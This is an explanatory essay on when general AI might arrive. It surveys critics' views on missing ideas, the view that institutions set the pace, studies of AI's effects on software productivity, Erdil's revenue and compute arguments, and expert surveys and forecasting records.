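Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough. He wants "neurosymbolic" systems, in which networks recognise patterns and classical programs help with planning and reasoning. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a 2026 experiment from Tufts University on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. With three blocks, a hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, while the best purely neural robot controller succeeded 34% of the time. With four, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time and the neural controllers never did. The hybrid also used far less energy. However, the puzzle is close to ideal for a conventional planner, so the result is better evidence for hybrids on such tasks than for hybrids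 in general.

Marcus now says that the companies have quietly taken his advice. At the World Science Festival he said that the "harness", the ordinary software around an agent's language model, is symbolic AI. The harness can be large. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that the code of Anthropic's programming assistant, which the company accidentally published in March, had more than 500,000 lines, and that one study estimated 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop.

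If the missing part is loops and a Python interpreter, however, AI systems now have it. Much of a harness handles permissions and files and contains no knowledge of the task's subject. Marcus's broader claim is about reliability. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, February 2026) argues that general intelligence requires robust competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on well-known tasks don't establish.

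Marcus has given no clear date for AGI in these statements. The closest is his prediction that by the end of the decade neurosymbolic AI "may well eclipse pure scaling", quoted in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025). He also has a bet with Miles Brundage about ten difficult tasks for AI. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, Marcus estimated that the model might meet one or two of the ten criteria.

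### Chollet and program search

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, thinks the missing part is the ability to learn new things efficiently. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, he believes the focus on scale blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence. In late 2025, he said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

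Chollet's remedy is a form of program induction much like DreamCoder's. Deep learning would guide the search for a program, and, according to The Decoder, the system would keep adding useful abstractions to its library of building blocks. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build a system that needs very little extra training for each new challenge.

Search can achieve a surprising amount with hardly any computing power. In 2026, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network, which they describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They present it as a proof of concept and don't recommend giving up neural networks.

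In March 2026, the Lightcone podcast (2026) presented Chollet as still thinking that general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach. The episode also discussed "AGI by 2030?", so people could ask whether a method may be missing while still debating quite early dates.

### LeCun and learned world models

Yann LeCun helped to invent modern deep learning and does not want to replace it, but he objects to language models. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world, and that a network should gain this largely by watching the world.

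LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers that describes it abstractly. Another predicts the list for what comes next, rather than every pixel. Kurir's *Pametniji od pacova* gives his example of a pencil standing upright on a fingertip. Even a small child knows that it will fall when released, but nobody can predict in which direction. A good model should predict the fall and ignore the direction. A robot could use the same abstract predictions to compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one.

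He supports this by comparing amounts of data, as Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports. A language model might train on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes without reading anything. But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a megabyte of it probably contains much less new information than a megabyte of text. The comparison shows that video is a plentiful source of data, but not that text is insufficient.

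According to Kurir, LeCun also says that language models essentially store and reproduce what they have learned, which is hard to reconcile with the new proofs they have produced. His point about physical work is stronger, since teaching robots to iron or load a dishwasher remains difficult. HLMI requires such physical skills, but general AI defined only by thinking does not.

LeCun gives the clearest date of the three. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said in September 2026 that intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge eventually, but not within three years. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic do in theirs.

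### Limits that disappeared

Supporters of scaling can reply that critics have often mistaken a temporary weakness for a permanent one. The best recent example is ARC-AGI-3, from Chollet's own test series. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan, much as in Frostbite. Before its launch, the organisers expected even an AI that could solve the games to need more actions than people.

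On September 3, 2026, however, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored up to 99.9%, and that in a comparable run it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. Astra needed less experience of each new game than people did, which DeepMind's network could not achieve in 2016.

Prior knowledge probably explains much of the change. When a reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to Frostbite while the network starts from nothing, Lake and colleagues agreed and said their point was that machines would need rich prior knowledge too. They expected this knowledge to take the form of intuitive theories, but pretraining on an enormous amount of text turned out to be another way to provide it.

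Both sides can find support in how Astra played. It took notes on objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. With access to a computer, it wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a model of moving guards. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had long said that AI needed symbolic models of the world. Astra's play does suggest that such models are useful. But nobody designed the notation for Astra, so it also suggests that a trained network can produce the symbols by itself. That weakens the case for waiting until researchers work out how to build them in.

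Astra's score also depended on the harness, the software around the model. With a standard harness, which let it keep only its visible notes, its best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of AGI, and Marcus thinks the key question is how robust the ability is.

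So confident claims that networks can never do some particular thing have a poor record. That record is weaker evidence against the general claim that something is missing, because researchers overcame several limits only after changing the method. A critic who said in 2020 that larger networks trained only to predict text would not be enough could fairly point to reinforcement learning and long chains of thought as the additional ideas.

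### A missing idea and an early date

Someone can believe that an idea is missing and still expect general AI soon. Hassabis still lists continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Yet in October 2026 he brought his forecast for AGI forward to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, tries to put numbers on the wait. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years so far will probably last about as long again. A simple version is:

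chance of waiting more than t further years = a / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so a = 9, which gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He thinks the real waits will be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than it used to and AI is beginning to help them. Developing the new idea might also be quick. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power for a new method already exists.

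The formula is only a rough guide, based on a single gap between discoveries. It also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another idea as important as the transformer. That idea may not be the one general AI needs, or general AI may need several.

Alexander expects the companies to try other methods as soon as language models stop improving, and they may have some ready. LeCun is less optimistic. He says none of the leading companies can risk falling behind by leaving the dominant approach. If he is right, the search for alternatives would fall to smaller groups.

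AI might also help find the missing idea. A language model that can't keep learning from experience could still help invent a method for doing so, because researchers can test many such methods by training a small network and measuring the result. But some ideas work only at a large scale, and researchers could wrongly reject them after a small experiment.

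## The view that institutions and the economy set the pace

Even if general AI needs no new idea, it could change the world slowly. On this view, AI keeps improving quickly, perhaps until it can do most human work, while companies, hospitals and courts take decades to reorganise around it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a "normal" technology can be important. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and expect its use in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind its invention.

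Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast society changes. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many heads of AI companies. They also disagree with people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed.

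Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. Others answer that AI may speed up drug discovery but that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the second group, then ask how to make the trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in simulations. They therefore don't claim that institutions impose a fixed delay, and they give no date for general AI.

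Progress in AI itself is poor evidence for or against this position, and what happens after a model's release is more relevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it.

They allow one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk by Narayanan, defends the framework "unless and until" that happens. Narayanan adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

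### Able to do the work, doing it, and showing up in the statistics

Robots are technically capable of far more work than they can do economically. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Yet they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%, not counting any delay from objections by regulators, customers or trade unions.

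Common milestones differ in which of Sarma and colleagues' three moments (ability, use or measurable effect) they depend on:

| Milestone | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AGI, as the abilities of a well-educated adult | What AI can do |
| HLMI, full automation of labor | What AI can do, and at what cost |
| SAR | What AI can do, judged by what one AI company would prefer |
| Most cognitive labor automated | Use across the economy |
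| Transformative AI | Effects as large as those of the industrial revolution |
| US economic growth above 5% a year | Output statistics |

The last three, unlike the first three, require changes in how the rest of the economy works. Forecasters don't always distinguish the two groups. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) defines AGI as the point at which most purely cognitive labor is "automatable", but its chart caption refers to when that labor "will be fully automated". A forecaster who shares Kapoor and colleagues' view could expect decades between the two.

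Cotra (2026) notes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. Cotra's own milestones depend on what would happen to output if people disappeared from a sector. Farms, for example, have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but it would all stand idle without farm workers. The earliest milestone, "adequacy", comes when machines can just barely keep a sector producing by themselves. Because this milestone tests ability, AI could reach it in a sector where most firms still employed people.

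### What happens to output when programmers use AI

Software is a good place to look for delays between ability and output, because programmers adopted AI early and almost every step of their work leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

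Output did double, but only in the tenth month, when the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2 a month. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to other developers in the same month. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

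Developers did seem to benefit more from the tools with practice. In a month-by-month analysis, they produced about 1.5 times as much after three months with the tools and twice as much after nine. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Both findings fit the view that people and existing systems slow AI down, even at a company keen to use it.

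But the same company also got round one human bottleneck, code review, within months. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is reassuring but fairly crude evidence of quality, since a bad design can cause trouble for years without anyone reversing it.

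A pull request is also not a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

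| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people take time to find good ones. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

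They explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains at each stage. Their estimates imply that more code is a very poor substitute for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. A simplified version of their model, giving code and review equal weight, is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from their estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21. Ten times the code raises it to 1.26, which is about the most that more code alone can achieve. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

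The formula is the strongest argument for slow effects, but it also shows how the delay could end. The ceiling of 1.26 applies only while the amount of review stays the same. If AI can also review code, the ceiling rises, and the company that He and colleagues studied had begun to use AI this way. The slowest human stage therefore limits output only until AI can do that stage and the organisation allows it to.

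### Small effects on the whole economy

The effects across the US economy are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which don't add to US output, and finds that the buildout raised GDP by about 0.3%. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the stock market boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more.

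These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, and would be much the same if the new data centres went unused. Furman's estimate leaves out any gain from using AI. Furman thinks a small one has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it little or not at all. Its effects on jobs are small and mixed, and the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

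AI could have a small effect because firms are slow to use it or because it still can't do most of their work, so a small effect doesn't confirm that institutions set the pace. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made from 240 paid freelance projects, the best agent matched professional quality on 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even clients eager to use it would have had to give most of these projects to people. But the figure was 2.5% eight months earlier, so lack of ability may not remain an explanation for long. If AI comes to do most such projects well and productivity still barely moves, that will be much better evidence that slow institutions are the cause.

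### Erdil's argument for a late date

Ege Erdil, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, also expects a long wait, but mainly because of computing power and data. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, or around 2045, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

One part of the argument extrapolates revenue growth. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Scaling this up to the world, and allowing for the smaller share of such jobs elsewhere, gives roughly $20 trillion, which Erdil takes as the revenue at which AI would be doing all remote work. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

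Erdil's late date comes almost entirely from his expectation that growth will slow down first. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. For AI, he thinks it plausible that the growth rate will fall by around 30% with each doubling. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. At a constant growth rate, all seven take seven years. With Erdil's slowdown, each takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and the seven take 26 years.

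The other part concerns computing power. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10²¹, as much as four million brains. He expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. On current price trends, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the power of all human brains in 20 years. To support his expectation, he points out that in early 2025 each of the world's top AI chips, or its equivalent, earned about $10,000 a year, close to world output per person. This had not grown since ChatGPT's release, even though the models were far better. But nobody knows how much computing power a brain's work requires, and an estimate ten or a hundred times lower would bring the date much closer.

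Erdil still expects AI to have large effects. He and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the Dwarkesh Podcast describes both as convinced that explosive economic growth will come. Erdil expects that growth to follow broad automation. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth above 5% a year is between 2055 and 2060, ten to fifteen years after his date for remote work.

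He does not seem to have published a revised date in 2026. FutureSearch found that every forecaster in its comparison who revised between January and April moved to an earlier date. Revenue, the measure Erdil chose, has also grown very fast. In April 2025 he put the AI industry's annual revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars. By November 2026 the economist Jared Bernstein put it at just under $300 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. The two figures may cover different things, but even if revenue started at $90 billion, it has more than doubled each year.

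Growing from $300 billion to $20 trillion takes about six doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen by late 2032. If the slowdown Erdil expected started now, it would take until about 2044. A year and a half of fast growth has therefore not refuted him, but the slowdown has not appeared yet.

The target may be too high, because it assumes that AI will earn about as much as the workers it replaces. In Krugman's *Bubbel Trubbel* (2026), a conversation among three economists, Furman points out that customers can easily switch from one company's model to another's. Such competition could keep prices far below wages. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of what people earn, its revenue would be only $2 trillion, less than three doublings away.

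### AI research as the exception

In reply to both arguments, people who expect general AI soon say that AI research needs very little adoption by anyone outside the company doing it. A company that develops a model can use it on its own code the same day, without waiting for a regulator or retraining a hospital's staff. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) builds this into its "automated coder" milestone, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, regardless of what other employers would choose.

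There is some evidence that the process has started. According to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration. Kapoor and colleagues also take this possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. Erdil is more sceptical. He argues that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code, and that new methods require large experiments, so adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon bring little benefit. But he calls his arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in algorithms will become ten times faster for at least a few months without much more hardware.

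Even if AI research speeds up greatly, it is unclear from the reply how AI would learn jobs done outside the laboratory. A laboratory can generate as many programming problems as it needs, but without patients or a factory it can't give a model experience of nursing or manufacturing. Better learning methods might need less of this experience, or companies might have to let AI gain it by working alongside their staff for years. In the second case, the arrival of general AI would depend on adoption, even if general AI is defined only by ability.

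Laboratories also rely on the rest of the economy for money. Bernstein counts more than $1 trillion that the industry has invested since 2024 and about $6 trillion that it plans to invest through 2030. He estimates that the industry would need revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion, seven to ten times the present level, to justify the investment. If customers are slow to find profitable uses for AI, investors may stop paying for new chips before the laboratories have automated their own research. Slow institutions would then delay general AI itself as well as its effects.

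## What surveys and forecasters say, and how their forecasts have fared

Surveys show how common each expectation is beyond the people who argue for it in public. AI researchers' pooled forecast for when machines will outperform human workers is 2042 or 2098, depending on how the question is worded. The median forecast for AGI is about 2050 among a panel of experts and 2030 among Metaculus users. Similar groups have also made many short-term predictions, and since 2022 most of them have underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

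### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to published AI researchers four times. Portfolio gives the dates by which their pooled answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI:

| Survey | Date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait shrank by 27 years in eight years. The forecast date for full automation of labor also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in December 2024. The December 2024 answers, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, predate most of the progress in reasoning and mathematics. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047 as the most recent figure.

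For that round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at such venues. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as several of their chief executives seem to, the survey's date is later than the average for the whole field.

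When the response rate is low, people with unusual views may be keener to take part. To reduce this risk in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation paid respondents and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. One bias that AI Impacts could measure would make the date slightly too late, because people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others but were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond. AI Impacts recommends treating all the forecasts as rough estimates.

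### How the wording changes the date

The 56-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is the largest effect of wording. Adoption and physical work may help explain it, but Grace and colleagues also point to the order of the questions. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. In 2023 respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs, ahead of healthcare and management, perhaps because they found the difficulties of their own work easiest to imagine.

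Another answer from December 2024 fits this explanation, because the more specific question again produced the later date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, which is 12 years after the date for HLMI. But machines that do every task better than people should be at least as good as people at unsolved mathematics, so the mathematics date should not be the later one.

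Asking for probabilities instead of years also makes the forecast dates later, and in 2023 it doubled the expected wait for HLMI. AI Impacts assigns respondents to the two versions at random, so the groups should have the same views on average. The raw answers about full automation of labor show a similar effect (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Respondents asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years, while those asked for years reached 10% at 40 years.

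Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts. AI Impacts gives them equal weight, so its published date is a compromise between two quite different sets of answers.

### From three answers to one date

Each respondent provides three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, someone might expect HLMI with a probability of 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To get a probability for every other year, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that rises from 0 to 1 over time. Two numbers determine the shape of the curve, so it can pass exactly through two of the points but usually not all three. The computer therefore looks for the curve with the smallest total squared error:

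error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Here the p's are the respondent's probabilities and the q's are the probabilities on the curve for the same years.

Squared error is a poor measure of fit for probabilities near 0 and 1. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Squared error treats this gap as no worse than one between 50% and 60%, even though the curve cuts the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three of each respondent's points. These represent individuals much better but barely change the pooled result.

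The method of pooling matters far more. AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose three people give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of existing by 2040. The average is 34%, even though two of the three think it very unlikely. The median is 10%. Averaging the years instead would not give a useful result, because some respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years.

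Adamczewski took the median and combined the answers about HLMI with those about full automation of labor, since they seem to describe nearly the same event. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The survey's published 50% date for HLMI was 2047, so these choices make a difference of 26 years. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, but thinks that any summary should include the disagreement among experts. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

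The survey is therefore more reliable for tracking how forecasts change than for dating HLMI. AI Impacts has kept the questions and method almost the same, so wording and pooling can't easily explain why the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

### Whether researchers expect a breakthrough

In the survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That question was about methods rather than timing, and a more recent survey shows that researchers can doubt current methods without expecting a long wait. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought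 current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

Yet 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the respondents must have thought, like Hassabis, both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is at most five years away. The sample is small, and the survey's definition of AGI is fairly undemanding. It requires a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on.

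### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, together with "superforecasters", who have done exceptionally well on earlier forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. AGI, as the panel's question defines it, has to meet these conditions:

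- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

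These years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8, the chance that it does, gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Still, quoting 2050 as the year by which experts gave AGI a 50% chance makes them sound several years more optimistic than they were.

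The question also depends on what the panel will believe. In the Cybernews survey, about a fifth of researchers thought AGI already existed, so a majority could take years to agree even after a system met the conditions. A similar question from 2025 caused trouble. It asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism. Someone completely sure that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to judge it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes the further objection that even the slow scenario contained a kind of household robot that Metaculus users didn't expect until mid-2032.

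Experts' general expectations have changed only slightly. The panel uses a ten-level scale of technological importance, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI's level by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Metaculus

80,000 Hours considers Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) both too strict and too lax. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 Metaculus users was November 8, 2030. They gave the system a 25% chance of arriving before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of arriving after October 2036.

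A single system has to meet all the conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine. A mirror of the question on another site, also called *When will the first general AI system be devised*, specifies that participants can send text, images and audio. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must also have robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions, show expertise in many fields, pass hard intelligence tests and explain its actions. The panel's definition has no robotic condition, which makes the earlier date more surprising. But the Metaculus question doesn't require the system to do anyone's job or to be affordable.

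The median has moved a great deal:

| Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The 2033 figure comes from the Longterm Wiki's stored copy of the page. Many individual forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025. In FutureSearch's comparison, they included Amodei, Lifland and Peter Wildeford, who has an excellent forecasting record. Todd was the only forecaster in the comparison who moved his date earlier.

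Changes of this kind can be reasonable. Forecasters who know they will soon want to move their date earlier should do so at once, so good forecasts should be about as likely to move one way as the other. A long series of moves in the same direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier in every round, although each round surveyed different people.

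These groups' forecasts differ partly because of who chooses to take part. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people for a survey about AI progress in 2025, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The researchers that AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time used nearly the same definition, but their pooled date was 12 years later. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is near have more reason to be interested in the question of when it will arrive.

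### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasts of general AI can't be checked until much later, but many of the same people have also predicted test scores and revenues, which can be checked sooner. The oldest set of forecasts, from a 2016 survey, did well at first. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by about the time of ChatGPT, and judged them "just right" on the whole. By then, AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry.

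Forecasts made in 2022 turned out much worse. That year, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on risks to humanity, which also had questions about AI, climate technology and weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
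| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Excessive caution about technology in general doesn't explain this, since the same people were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

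The people AI Digest recruited knew more about recent AI, and they did much better. At the beginning of 2025 they forecast the best scores for the end of the year:

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
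| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record to 24% around that time, so for some respondents the forecast implied a smaller increase than it appears to. Their revenue forecasts were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but even with the correct one, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion. Respondents also overestimated how worried the American public would become about technology.

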